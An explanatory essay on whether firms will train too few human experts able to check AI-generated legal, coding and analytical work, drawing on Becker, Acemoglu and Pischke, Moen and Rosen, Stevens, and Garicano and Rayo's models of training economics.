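# Will firms underinvest in training the human experts needed to oversee AI?

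## What overseeing AI work requires and why training is in question

Firms in law, software, consulting and finance are giving AI a growing share of the drafting, coding and analysis that their newest employees used to do, and they rely on experienced people to check the results. Most of those people learned to judge such work by doing it early in their careers, while a firm paid them. Economists and lawyers have begun to ask whether firms will keep training enough people to replace them. This question extends an older one in labour economics about who pays to train workers who can then leave and use the training elsewhere.

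A senior lawyer checking a supply contract drafted by an AI system might find a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its obligations when something beyond its control, such as a war or a flood, gets in the way. The clause reads well and would suit many deals, but the lawyer has to decide whether it suits this deal, in this jurisdiction, with this counterparty. In Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins use such a clause as an example. They trace this kind of judgement to years of drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting through dozens of negotiations, and having a senior partner tear one's work apart and explain why. They also point out that a plausible but slightly wrong clause, unlike an invented citation, is not easy to catch.

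Ng (2026), in *If AI does the junior work, how do we develop Australia's future senior lawyers?*, recalls the same education from the junior's side. The first draft that came back covered in comments was both work for a client and part of an apprenticeship. If AI writes the first draft, the firm has less reason to hire the junior, and it is no longer obvious where the next lawyer able to check AI's drafts will come from.

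### The terms

The senior lawyer is an **overseer**, a person who can evaluate AI work in a field well enough to catch its errors and answer for the result. Someone who only signs off on the work is not an overseer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a 2026 paper on how organisations keep the ability to check automated work, treats expertise as useful because it improves error detection, and assigns no value to human approval in itself.

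**Junior work** means the simpler tasks that newcomers learn from while earning their salaries. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics writes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. That revenue covers the associate's salary, and the training is a by-product of the work.

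The skills the associate learns may be general or firm-specific, a distinction that goes back to Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*. A **general skill**, such as spotting a defective indemnity clause, is worth as much to other employers as to the one where the worker learned it. A **firm-specific skill**, such as knowing how a firm organises its old contracts, is worth something only at that firm.

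A firm that teaches general skills risks **poaching**, in which another firm hires the workers it paid to train. Garicano gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which would hesitate to spend millions on training analysts if JPMorgan could then hire them. A rival's gain from training it did not pay for is an **externality**, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Clients can also receive one if better-trained lawyers save them from losses that their fees do not reflect. **Underinvestment** means less training than would repay its cost, counting the gains to everyone, including the trainee, the rival and the client.

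### The supervision threshold

Garicano uses the term "supervision threshold" for the level of skill above which a person can correct AI and below which the person competes with it. He developed the idea with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong. His examples in Silicon Continent come mostly from law and coding. Drafting a standard non-disclosure agreement and writing a Python script to clean data are below the threshold, because AI can do both with very little human oversight. Tasks above it include recognising that an unusual business structure needs its own contract language, noticing a subtle security flaw in AI-written code, and realising that AI has produced something plausible but false.

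Pay and employment prospects differ sharply above and below the threshold. A person above it can use AI to apply their expert judgement to far more work than before. For a person below it, AI offers roughly the same work at a much lower price. Nearly all newcomers to a profession start below the threshold, and they used to rise above it by doing the tasks that AI has taken over. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Garicano compared them to a schoolchild who hands in essays written by ChatGPT. The essays are better than the child's own, and the child cannot see what is wrong with them and will not learn to without years of writing. The threshold also rises as AI improves, so newcomers have more to learn before they reach it.

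Garicano also describes an autonomy threshold. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk on his book with Li and Wu, defines it as the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone and replace the human. AI below the threshold is like cruise control, and AI above it is like a car that drives itself. The threshold is higher for messy work, in which many tasks depend on one another and on relationships between people. According to Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano thinks AI is already crossing it for a function in a well-specified program and for a routine contract clause. A firm needs nobody to supervise a task once AI has crossed the threshold, but it may still need overseers for harder, related tasks. People may once have learned to oversee those by doing the easier task.

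### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that firms train fewer people, that experts become scarce, so employers and clients must pay more to find one, and that the market trains fewer people than would be worthwhile, which is underinvestment. Counts of trainees are evidence about the first claim, and the pay of experienced staff is evidence about the second. Neither settles the third, which requires comparing the cost of training one more person with the gains to everyone from having that person trained. The recent fall in junior employment in occupations exposed to AI, for instance, is evidence about the first claim only.

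A made-up example shows how the first two can hold without the third. Suppose that training one lawyer to be an overseer costs $300,000 in salary and senior colleagues' time, and that the trainee's junior work earns $200,000 during that period. The net cost is $100,000. If a trained overseer adds $250,000 of value over a career, counting the gains to everyone, the training is worth it.

Now AI does the junior work for almost nothing, so the $200,000 from that work disappears. Training costs the full $300,000 and returns $250,000, so firms take on fewer trainees. Some years later, overseers are harder to find. Clients reserve them for the contracts where they matter most, overseers' fees go up, and the value of one more overseer rises to $300,000. Firms then resume training at a slower pace, just enough to keep the number of overseers steady. Fewer people train and experts are scarce, but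 firms are not underinvesting, because one more overseer would cost as much to train as they would add in value.

Firms underinvest in training only if some of the gains go to someone else. Suppose training a lawyer to oversee AI costs $300,000 and is worth $400,000, but $150,000 of that goes to a rival firm that hires the lawyer away for less than the lawyer is worth. The training firm and the trainee can together expect only $250,000, so they will not pay for the training, and $100,000 of net value is lost. The same loss can occur without a rival if the whole $400,000 would go to the trainee as higher wages, but the trainee has no savings and no bank will lend.

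If AI lets each senior professional oversee several times as much work, firms may train fewer people without causing a shortage of experts. They may also train as many people as they ever did and still train too few, because the worry about poaching is much older than AI. Even specialists can blur the difference between a decline in training and a market failure. Garicano told Epoch AI that the loss of the training ladder would be a large market failure. But Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, point out that the model he built with the economist Luis Rayo contains no externality. Any market failure in that setting would have to come from something else, such as trainees' inability to pay.

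### The premises that the evidence has to test

The argument that firms will train too few overseers requires six premises to be true. Whether each one is true may differ between fields, such as law and coding, and may change over the next ten years.

**Checking AI work takes expertise.** The force majeure clause illustrates this premise well, and Roberts and Wilkins argue that the premise will hold more strongly over time because better AI makes subtler errors. Other work is easier to check. A program may come with automatic tests that it either passes or fails, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that a better external checker can reduce the human expertise an organisation needs, at least while the checker is working. Garicano also allows for the reverse, where AI does all the difficult tasks and anybody can correct what remains. Firms would then have no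 special need for people with years of experience in a profession.

**People gain that expertise through practice on the job.** Afrouzi and colleagues describe entry-level tasks as "the curriculum" of a profession. Senior lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and researching precedents, and data scientists learn which data to distrust by working with a lot of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* calls the effort of explaining, correcting errors and reasoning under uncertainty "productive struggle", and argues that tools which let novices perform like experts make them less likely to become experts. Much of what juniors learn is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't write it down. Garicano remarks that if a manual could contain this knowledge, law schools would teach it. None of this establishes that the old junior work was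 a good way to learn, and Roberts and Wilkins concede that no one has ever demonstrated the educational value of reading documents in a warehouse late at night.

**The skill is general.** Other firms can poach a trained worker, which weakens a firm's incentive to pay for training. Roberts and Wilkins describe the resulting temptation: "firms don't need to train lawyers. They need trained lawyers." Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary on AI and professional judgement, argues, however, that part of senior expertise comes from years inside one organisation, learning how it handles its clients and problems, and that no firm can buy this part from outside. The more an overseer's value depends on such expertise, the more a firm hurts itself by not hiring juniors, and the weaker the case that it will neglect them for lack of an incentive. A firm could still neglect them by misjudging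 its own interest.

**Many trainees may be unable to pay for their own training.** Becker's answer to poaching was that workers would pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learned. Kellogg Insight (2026) quotes Rayo describing a bargain in which the master trains the apprentice, who in return works for a while for less than he or she produces. Raising cash for training is harder, because a lender cannot seize a borrower's skills if the loan goes bad, and an investor who buys a share of someone's future earnings cannot make that person work hard. Garicano could think of only one field, professional football, in which whoever trains someone collects a fee when that person moves. Loans for professional degrees exist, often with a government guarantee, but trainees still have to raise enough, and those with wealthy parents may be able to when others cannot.

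**AI is taking over the work that pays for juniors' training.** In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo start from the premise that juniors across the economy compensate firms for training by doing menial tasks, and that AI performs an increasing share of those tasks. The effect on training depends on how much of the value of juniors' work is lost and how much is gained elsewhere. An associate whose contract review has lost its value may do other work that clients will pay for, and Garicano and Rayo find that a career can remain viable if AI raises a fully trained expert's output enough. Firms might also hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI output, which Garicano suggests as one way to keep some practice without the routine work.

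**Firms will want overseers later.** The Brookings commentary argues that today's gains from AI depend on people who developed their judgement before AI existed and who will retire. If a whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually have no seniors to recruit. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, also raises the possibility that too few people will be able to direct, evaluate and override powerful AI systems. That shortage will matter to firms only if they still want people to check AI's work, which depends on how often AI makes mistakes, who bears the resulting losses and what the law requires.

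The loss of paid junior work could by itself explain a fall in the number of trainees. Whether the skill is general and whether trainees can pay for training matter mainly for the separate claim of underinvestment. A study that leaves out these two questions cannot show that the market is training too few people, even if it finds a steep decline.

### If AI outgrows its overseers or trains them

The strongest opposing view is that AI may improve until human checking adds nothing. Garicano himself expects something close to this for simple tasks. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, he writes that a lawyer who reviews, signs and takes responsibility for an AI draft remains the supplier of the legal service, but that error rates are falling quickly and even cautious fields will eventually move to unsupervised AI unless the law keeps a human in place. Fewer and fewer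 people will then be good enough to add anything. In one of the scenarios he set out in 2025, organisations keep only a tiny group of super-experts for problems that AI cannot solve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) goes further, arguing that unstructured human review of a stronger system can make results worse while giving false assurance. If human checking will stop adding value in most professions, a fall in training is the right response, and spending on more trainees would be wasted.

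The other possibility is that AI teaches people faster than junior work did. Roberts and Wilkins imagine simulations that put a young lawyer through hundreds of negotiations in a fraction of the usual time, with AI comparing each draft to an expert's. In the made-up example, cutting the cost of training from $300,000 to $150,000 would make it worthwhile again at the original value of $250,000, even without the income from junior work. According to the Brookings commentary, AI could be such a tutor, but the products in common use probably aren't, because a student who wants the answer to a problem set can just ask for it. Roberts and Wilkins are concerned instead that simulations lack real stakes. People learn differently when a client's money depends on the draft, and pilots who have trained in simulators still fly as co-pilots before they fly alone. The first problem comes from how people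 use current products, so a firm that controls its trainees' tools could do something about it, but the second would apply to any simulation.

Firms cannot wait to see which of these possibilities comes true. Garicano is concerned about who will supervise AI in ten or fifteen years, about as long as a beginner takes to become a senior professional. A firm deciding how many juniors to hire in 2026 must therefore guess how much checking AI will need around 2040.

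## Who pays for general training in economic theory

In 1912 the English economist Arthur Pigou argued that employers have too little reason to invest in workers' skills, because a trained worker can quit and take those skills to another employer, as Acemoglu and Pischke recount in their survey of the theory, *Beyond Becker* (1999). In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou gave other examples of investments that benefit people who pay nothing for them. A lighthouse guides ships that nobody can easily charge, and a lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street. Investors count only their own returns, so they invest too little in such things, and a government can correct this with a subsidy. Training looks like another case, since a rival that poaches a trained analyst seems to get the training for free.

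Becker disagreed, because the rival has to pay the analyst.

### Becker's answer to the poaching argument

His reasoning starts from a competitive labour market, in which many firms bid for the same workers and workers can change jobs at no cost. Suppose one firm teaches a worker a general skill. Other firms that use the skill will offer a wage up to the value of the worker's higher output. The firm that did the training has to match their offers, so the worker's wage rises by as much as the worker's output, and the firm earns nothing extra. Expecting this, the firm will not pay for the training. The worker gets the whole gain in later wages, and so will pay for the training by accepting a lower wage while it lasts.

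Becker's equation for the training period sets what the firm gains from the worker equal to what it spends:

MP₀′ + G = W₀ + C

MP₀′ is what the trainee could produce by spending all the time on ordinary work, W₀ is the wage during training, and C is the full cost of training, including any output lost while the trainee learns. G is the present value of the firm's later profit from the trained worker, which is output minus wage in each later year. In a competitive market, workers with a general skill earn what they produce, so G is zero and the training wage equals the trainee's potential output minus the whole cost of training (W₀ = MP₀′ − C).

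For example, a trainee might produce $50,000 of output during a year of training whose only cost is $20,000 of senior staff time. The firm pays the trainee the difference, $30,000. Once trained, the worker produces and earns $80,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for someone without the training. The trainee therefore gives up $20,000 for one year to earn $30,000 more in every later year. The firm breaks even throughout, so it loses nothing if the worker resigns as soon as the training ends.

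In Becker's model, poaching does not discourage general training, though people often cite him for the view that it does. He took up what he called "the old argument" and agreed that firms which paid for general training would suffer a capital loss whenever a trained worker left, but he replied that firms can shift the cost to the trainees. He also rejected the comparison with research. A firm can copy a rival's unpatented process without paying for it, but nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it, and that person will ask for a wage to match. A rival that hires the trained worker in the example pays 80 for 80 of output. Acemoglu and Pischke remark that in such a market there is, in a sense, always complete poaching, and it does no harm.

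Becker's example of an employer that ignored this logic was the American military. It paid for much of its recruits' training in skills that civilian firms could use, then paid its skilled people less than those firms did. Recruits readily signed up for skilled jobs, but those who learned more civilian skills were less likely to re-enlist. When Becker wrote, well over 90 per cent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. The military could afford this because it did not have to make a profit, but a company that did the same would attract too many trainees and keep too few of them once they were trained.

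Becker concluded that, unlike general training, the firm and the worker will share both the cost of and the return on training in firm-specific skills, because the firm loses its investment if the worker quits and the worker loses theirs if the firm dismisses them. He also concluded that the firm will pay somewhat more than the worker could earn elsewhere, to discourage quitting. Most training at work mixes general and firm-specific skills, and the firm's share of the cost grows with the firm-specific part.

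### When the trainee cannot pay

This holds only if the trainee can work for a wage of 30. Suppose the wage cannot fall below 40, perhaps because of a minimum wage or a union pay scale, or because the trainee cannot live on less without a loan. The firm now spends 60 on wages and training for a worker who produces 50, and loses 10. Because it will have to pay the full 80 after the training, it can never earn the 10 back, so it does not train.

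The training would have cost 20 and added 30 a year to output, or 60 over two years. Forgoing it is underinvestment, even though no rival has taken any of the return. Becker attributed the problem to workers' difficulty in financing investment in themselves. He noted that shielding firms from competition for labour would also give them a reason to train, because general skills would then be in effect firm-specific, but he thought it much more efficient to help workers borrow, for instance by insuring their loans.

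If nobody monitors the training, even a trainee who can borrow or has plenty of savings might refuse to work for 30 in return for it, because the firm could promise training and then assign routine production work all year. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that mentoring, advice and practice are difficult to write into a contract and difficult for a court to check. Trainees also cannot rely much on a firm's reputation, because outsiders see little of what happens inside the firm, and its trainees' later earnings also depend on their ability and effort. Partly for this reason, outside agencies and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, monitor apprenticeships in Germany.

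In a competitive market, firms will not pay for general training even when trainees cannot. A firm would still have no way to recover its money, since it must later pay the trained worker 80 for 80 of output.

### How wage compression lets firms pay

However, firms pay for some general training. Large German companies, for example, bear part of the cost of apprenticeships that teach largely general skills. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explain this by dropping the assumption of a competitive labour market. If workers cannot easily earn their full value elsewhere, a firm may be able to pay them less than the value of what they produce, and this gap may be larger when they are better trained.

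The condition for this is **wage compression**, a pay structure in which training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage. Write f(τ) for the yearly output of a worker with an amount τ of general training, and w(τ) for the wage. Wages are compressed if

f′(τ) > w′(τ)

so that a little more training adds more to output than to pay. The firm's profit before training costs, f(τ) − w(τ), then rises with training. If the worker cannot contribute and is sure to stay, the firm will train up to the point where the cost of a little more training equals f′(τ) − w′(τ), the extra profit it brings.

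Suppose the trained worker in the example still produces 80, but outside offers are weak enough that the firm need pay only 72. An untrained worker produces and earns 50, as before, so training raises output by 30 and the wage by 22. With the wage floor at 40, the firm loses 10 in the training year and then makes 8 a year, so it comes out 6 ahead if the worker stays for two years after training. The firm and the trainee each pay half the cost of the training, even though the skill would be just as useful to the firm's competitors. The trainee pays by working for 40 instead of 50, and earns 22 more in each later year.

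Turnover now matters, unlike in Becker's model. If half the trainees leave as soon as their training ends, the firm makes an average of only 8 per trainee, which does not cover the 10 it lost. Acemoglu and Pischke find that firms pay for less general training when workers are more likely to leave.

A firm that underpays all its workers by the same amount has no incentive to pay for their general training. Suppose it pays 42 to a worker who produces 50, and 72 to one who produces 80. It makes 8 on each, so it has no reason to pay to train the first to produce as much as the second. This is true even if no worker ever leaves, because retaining trained workers helps a firm recover its training costs only if they are more profitable than untrained ones.

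Booth and Zoega, in *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?*, add that for a firm to gain from training, the gap between a worker's output and wage has to grow in money terms, but not as a proportion of output. A firm that paid every worker 90 per cent of what they produced would pay 45 to an untrained worker who produced 50, and 72 to a trained worker who produced 80. Its profit per worker would rise from 5 to 8, giving it some reason to train even though its pay could look quite fair across levels of seniority.

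In Becker's model a minimum wage can only reduce general training, but in this kind of market it can also give firms a reason to pay for it. If the firm that pays untrained workers 42 and trained workers 72 faces a minimum wage of 47, its profit on an untrained worker falls from 8 to 3, while its profit on a trained one stays at 8. Training now adds 5 a year to the firm's profit, which justifies a course costing less than 10 if the worker stays two years afterwards. The minimum wage may also stop trainees from paying for training themselves, so its overall effect depends on the case.

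Firms may pay even when trainees could borrow all they needed. If several firms compete for the trainee in the example and each expects to make 16 later, they will bid the training wage up to 46. The trainee then gives up 4 of the 20 cost, and the firm pays 16. But compression also reduces the trainee's gain from 30 a year to 22. More compression makes firms willing to pay a larger share of the cost, and it can raise or lower the total amount of training, depending on who was paying at the margin.

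It also does not raise training to the level that would be worthwhile for everyone. If the training cost 35 instead of 20, the firm with a wage floor of 40 would lose 25 in the first year and recover only 16, so it would not train the worker, even though the worker's higher output over two years would be worth 60.

### Why outside offers fall short

Several ordinary features of labour markets can produce this pattern. Changing jobs takes time and may mean a spell out of work, so a worker and their current employer both have something to lose by parting, and they bargain over it. If the firm gets a fixed share of what the worker produces, its profit grows with the worker's skill, even if skilled workers bargain as well as less skilled ones.

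Rival firms may also not know what a worker has learned. Acemoglu and Pischke credit this explanation to Katz and Ziderman, who suggested in 1990 that employers will not pay in full for skills they cannot verify. Acemoglu and Pischke published a related model in 1998 about workers' ability. In a simple version, a firm trains its recruits before it knows which of them suit the work, finds out by the end of the training, and keeps the good ones. Other firms can see that an applicant was trained, but not why the applicant left the first firm.

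Suppose that 50 of 100 recruits are unsuited to the job and produce nothing, and that 5 of the 50 good ones leave for private reasons. Only 5 of the 55 people looking for work are then good, so other firms offer an eleventh of what a good worker produces. The first firm can keep its remaining 45 good workers by matching that offer. If it gives them more training, their output rises by the full amount, but their outside offers rise by only an eleventh as much. The firm gains in this way because the training is most useful to able workers. If it raised everyone's output equally, outside offers would rise as fast as output, and the firm would have no reason to pay for the training.

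Firm-specific knowledge can have a similar effect. A worker who knows how to use a piece of software is more useful to a firm if they also know what the firm is trying to do with it. The general skill is then worth more at that firm than elsewhere, so the firm may pay to improve it. The firm will not pay if each kind of knowledge adds the same amount to output with or without the other.

Competition from rival firms may not close the gap between what workers earn and what they produce. If a worker earns 72 and produces 80, a rival could offer 75 and still profit. But finding such workers is expensive, and if the current employer bids up to 80, the rival has no profit left to cover the search. When rivals can't observe ability, they also tend to win the workers they have overvalued, because the current employer knows what each worker is worth and stops matching only when the offer is too high.

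### When poaching does cause underinvestment

Once workers earn less than they produce, a rival that hires a trained one gains something it did not pay for, so Pigou's argument applies again. Suppose the trained worker in the example is certain to leave for a rival that pays 72, and stays there two years. The worker gains 22 a year, or 44 in all, and the rival gains 16. The training is worth 60 in total, but the worker and the training firm together will not spend more than 44 on it. If it costs 50, it will not happen, even if the trainee can borrow freely and sign any contract with the training firm.

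Daron Acemoglu formalised this argument in 1997, in a model where workers have to search for jobs. As he and Pischke later summarised it, training is too low because part of the gain goes to future employers, who are unknown when the training takes place. A student loan would not help, because the trainee's lack of money is not the cause.

Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, reached a similar result for skills that some other firms can use but for which competition is limited. She found that the problem is worst at intermediate levels of competition. If only one firm can use a skill, it has no rivals to lose trained workers to, so it collects the return on training. If very many firms can use the skill, the workers collect the return. If only a few can, trained workers can move to another firm but are paid less than their full value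 there, and the new employer keeps the difference. Firms then train too few workers and invest too much in purely firm-specific skills, which rivals cannot use.

Hidden information can encourage firms to train, but it can also add to the loss. If only the employer knows what a trained worker is worth, the worker may end up in the wrong firm. *Labour Contracts and Efficiency in On-the-Job Training* (Stevens, 1994) shows that this may compound the externality between firms. Of the contracts Stevens compares in a simple example, the one that lets the firm choose the wage deals best with both problems.

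Underinvestment may occur both because trainees cannot pay for training and because rival firms benefit from it, and in practice it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, models a market with both causes. She concludes that requiring firms to train, or funding a training subsidy from a tax on profits, could make some people better off and nobody worse off, whichever cause is responsible.

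### Contracts that could remove the problem

Moen and Rosen (2002), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, question whether the rival's gain is a windfall. In their model, some firms are better at training workers and others are better at using experienced ones. Poaching is useful because it moves workers from the firms that train them well to the firms that use them well. Poaching firms have to spend money to find and test candidates, and more of these firms enter the market until the expected profit from hiring only just covers that expense.

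In the example, if the rival typically has to spend 16 on recruitment to get one trained worker, its later profit of 16 only covers that cost. The training is then worth 44 to society rather than 60, and the worker and the training firm already take all 44 into account. Training that costs 50 should not happen, because it costs more than it is worth.

The result holds only if the firm and its trainee act in their joint interest, and Moen and Rosen describe several contracts that would lead them to do so. The firm can commit to paying experienced workers the full value of what they produce, and recover the cost of training through a low wage beforehand. It can in effect sell the job to the worker, who pays at the start and keeps all the proceeds. It can also charge a fee for quitting, equal to the profit it loses. A worker who earns 72 a year, produces 80 and leaves with two years left would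 owe 16. The worker would then move only if the new job was better by more than the firm's loss.

If firms cannot make such commitments and set experienced workers' pay later, they will pay too little. Workers will then search too hard for other jobs. For example, a worker who produces 80 and earns 72 gains 6 by moving to a job that pays 78, but the firm loses 8. Turnover is therefore too high, and firms usually train too little. Even so, Moen and Rosen find that a training subsidy on its own would reduce welfare. Wasteful job changes lower the value of training to society by as much as they lower it for the firm and the worker, so more training would not correct the problem. A tax on firms that poach might, because it would reduce turnover.

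Moen and Rosen disagree with Acemoglu largely because they make different assumptions about how people look for work. They assume that workers of different skill search in separate markets, as they might if firms advertised the level they required. When more people train, more vacancies open for people at that level, and nobody else's prospects change. In Acemoglu's model, everyone searches in the same pool. Training makes the average applicant more profitable, so more firms post vacancies, and even people who did not train find jobs more easily. Those who paid for the training do not get that part of the benefit. Moen and Rosen defend their assumption as a useful benchmark and do not insist that real markets are completely separate.

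### Which assumptions fit the skill of overseeing AI

Much of an overseer's skill is general. If rivals could see how good a lawyer was at catching bad clauses, and lawyers could easily change firms, Becker's model would apply. Firms would not pay for the training, poaching would do no harm, and the supply of overseers would depend on whether trainees could live on the training wage. But where knowing a firm's own clients and systems makes general judgement more valuable, the firm has a reason to pay for training in both.

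But rivals probably cannot see this skill very well. Much of a good reviewer's work is stopping errors before they reach a client, and only people who saw the drafts know about those errors. An interviewer can test an applicant's knowledge of contract law more easily than whether the applicant would notice the one bad clause in a long document that reads well. The current employer therefore knows more than rivals about how good its reviewers are, as in the 1998 model, and can probably keep the better ones while paying them less than they are worth. Of all the theories here, this one gives the best reason to expect firms to pay for training overseers. It should apply less to programmers who review code on public projects, where any employer can read their comments.

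Trainees also find it harder to pay for training when the skills are difficult to observe. A young lawyer has less reason to accept a low wage while learning a skill that other firms will not recognise, and she cannot easily check whether she will practise judgement or spend a year approving AI drafts. A respected certificate for overseers would help with both problems, but it would also make overseers easier to poach. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that certifying skills may reduce the training firms pay for, if firms were paying because rivals could not see what their workers had learned. A certificate would do most good where trainees have the money to pay for training or can borrow it.

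The difficulty of judging reviewers also weakens Moen and Rosen's reply, because firms that cannot identify good reviewers cannot run a separate market for them. Strong and weak reviewers will apply for the same jobs, which is closer to Acemoglu's single pool, and some of the value of training will go to future employers and other applicants. Stevens's intermediate case also reasonably describes markets where only a few firms employ a particular kind of specialist.

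Training an overseer takes years, so whoever pays for it has more at stake. Suppose the training in the example lasts three years instead of one, with the same yearly figures. The firm that lost 10 now loses 30. Earning back 8 a year, it needs the worker to stay almost four years after training instead of 15 months. In Becker's market, the trainee has to live on 30 a year for three years and gives up 60 in all. The slowness helps the firm in one way, because a rival cannot learn from a short trial whether someone catches mistakes that appear only a few times a year.

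Theory alone cannot determine which of these effects is largest. That depends on how far pay falls short of output as professionals gain experience, which would have to be measured from company records. It also depends on the 50 that the trainee produces while learning. Every calculation so far has kept that figure fixed, but AI may reduce it.

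## Models of a firm and its trainee when AI does the junior work

Suppose AI takes over most of the trainee's routine work, so that output during the training year falls from 50 to 10. The firm still pays a wage of 40, because the wage can go no lower, and still spends 20 on senior staff time. Its loss for the year rises from 10 to 50. If the worker then produces 80 a year and earns 72, the firm makes 8 a year. The worker must stay for more than six years after training for the firm to recover its loss, compared with 15 months before AI.

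Garicano calls this the **AI-Becker problem**. In Silicon Continent, he contrasts it with the worry about poaching and says firms now neglect general training because juniors produce nothing of value while they learn. At the rates he quotes for contract review, an associate who bills 2,000 hours a year brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million. He argues that firms used to tolerate the risk of losing trained people because juniors did valuable work while they trained, so without that work poaching also becomes a bigger threat.

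AI also makes it harder for trainees to pay for their own training, as Becker expected them to. With no wage floor, the trainee in the example would have earned $30,000 before AI. Now the competitive training wage is $10,000 of output minus $20,000 of training costs, so the trainee would have to pay the firm $10,000 and cover the year's living costs as well.

Yet the training may be more valuable than before. If AI has cut every untrained worker's output to 10, training still costs 20 but raises output by 70 a year instead of 30. If the trainee could earn 50 in an occupation that AI has not affected, the full cost is 60 and the gain is 30 a year, so the training pays for itself in two years. The training is worth doing in both cases, but it is hard to find someone able to pay for it. That would still be true if juniors could learn everything they needed from a simulator.

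### How a trainee with no money pays

A firm that decides how fast to teach has another way to get its money back. Garicano and Rayo (2017) model this in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*. In their model, a firm can pass on its general knowledge as quickly as it likes. The trainee has no savings, cannot borrow, and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. Neither side can rely on a court to enforce a promise to pay or teach later.

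The firm teaches the trainee enough to be useful, since an untrained trainee would produce nothing, and keeps what the trainee produces. It holds back the remaining knowledge as a reason to stay, because a trainee who was taught everything on the first day would not need to work in return for it. In the model the trainee earns nothing until the training is complete, which in practice would mean low pay.

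An earlier version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), works through the trade-off in whole years. Its reasoning can be applied to the example, in which a fully trained person produces 80 a year, using an interest rate of 10 per cent. If the firm holds back the last of its knowledge for one year, it can let the trainee produce about 73 in that year, because a trainee who could produce 75 would do better to leave at once than to work a year unpaid and produce 80 a year afterwards. If the firm takes two years, it has to start the trainee at 66 and then move up to 73, so it collects for an extra year but starts from a lower level. In present value at the start of training, the firm collects 73 from one year of training, 132 from two, 308 from ten and only 238 from twenty.

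Garicano and Rayo see signs of such slow teaching in professional firms. Management consultancies rotate juniors through many kinds of project, although partners are usually specialists, and insiders say that no associate should become good enough at one type of problem to set up alone. A former litigator described in the New York Times working 3,000 hours a year on drudgery such as changing the dates on securitisation documents. This evidence is anecdotal, and a firm might also rotate its juniors because broad experience makes them better consultants.

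Trainees can also compensate the firm for training with extra work. In the model in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019), they work inefficiently long and hard, partly on tasks unrelated to the knowledge they want. AI reduces the value of this extra work to the firm only if it can do those tasks too.

### Where Euler's number comes from

The exact result is easier to derive in continuous time. Write H for the yearly output of a fully trained person, T for the length of training in years, and r for the interest rate at which both sides discount the future. A trainee who leaves at time t, able to produce y(t) a year, has future earnings worth y(t)/r. One who stays earns nothing until T and H a year from then on, which at time t is worth (H/r) × exp(−r(T−t)). The trainee never gains by leaving early if y(t) is no more than

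y(t) = H × exp(−r(T−t))

The firm collects the output, so it has no reason to keep y(t) any lower. The trainee's output therefore grows at rate r until it reaches H at the end of training.

Discounted back to the start, what the firm collects at time t is exp(−rt) × H × exp(−r(T−t)), which equals H × exp(−rT) whatever t is. Over T years the firm earns

H × T × exp(−rT)

A longer training period gives the firm more time to collect, but lowers what it collects at each moment. The derivative with respect to T is H × exp(−rT) × (1 − rT), which is zero at T = 1/r. Output at the start is then H × exp(−1), or H/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. It appears because an amount that compounds continuously at rate r for 1/r years grows by a factor of e.

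With H at 80 and r at 10 per cent, training takes ten years, the trainee starts with a knowledge level of about 29, and the firm earns 294. With r at 20 per cent, training would take five years, but the trainee would start with the same knowledge. The firm gives this initial knowledge away because the trainee cannot pay for it.

### When AI raises the floor

Garicano and Rayo added AI to this bargain in 2025. They define the **expertise leverage ratio** as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They show that if the ratio is above e, a career is certain to be at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

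A simple way to reconstruct this is to add a floor, a, to the equations above. A trainee who produces less than a is useless to the firm, because AI does the same work for nothing. If a is below H/e, the firm's plan already starts above the floor and doesn't change. If a is higher, the firm has to bring the trainee up to a on the first day, which leaves only the knowledge between a and H to sell. Growing from a to H at the rate r takes ln(H/a)/r years, and the firm earns a × ln(H/a)/r. The 2013 paper has a matching result for trainees who arrive producing more than H/e. They get no free knowledge, and their output grows at r from its initial level. These formulas are a reconstruction from the earlier model, but they give the same cutoff and the same reduction in training time that Garicano and Rayo report.

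With H at 80 and interest at 10 per cent, the results are:

| Ratio H/a | Floor a | Years of training | Firm's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7 | 10 | 294 |
| 2 | 40 | 6.9 | 277 |
| 1.5 | 53.3 | 4.1 | 216 |
| 1.2 | 66.7 | 1.8 | 122 |

The firm's earnings start to fall when the ratio drops below e, but they fall slowly at first. At a ratio of 2, they are only 6 per cent below their old level, though training has shortened from ten years to seven. At 1.2, they are down by 59 per cent. Training can continue at ratios well below e.

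Up to a point, shortening the training is an improvement. The trainee still learns everything, and learns it sooner, because the firm can no longer prolong the teaching. Garicano and Rayo had already concluded that apprenticeships are inefficiently long, and that a minimum wage would raise welfare in their model. Shorter or even less profitable training is therefore weak evidence of harm.

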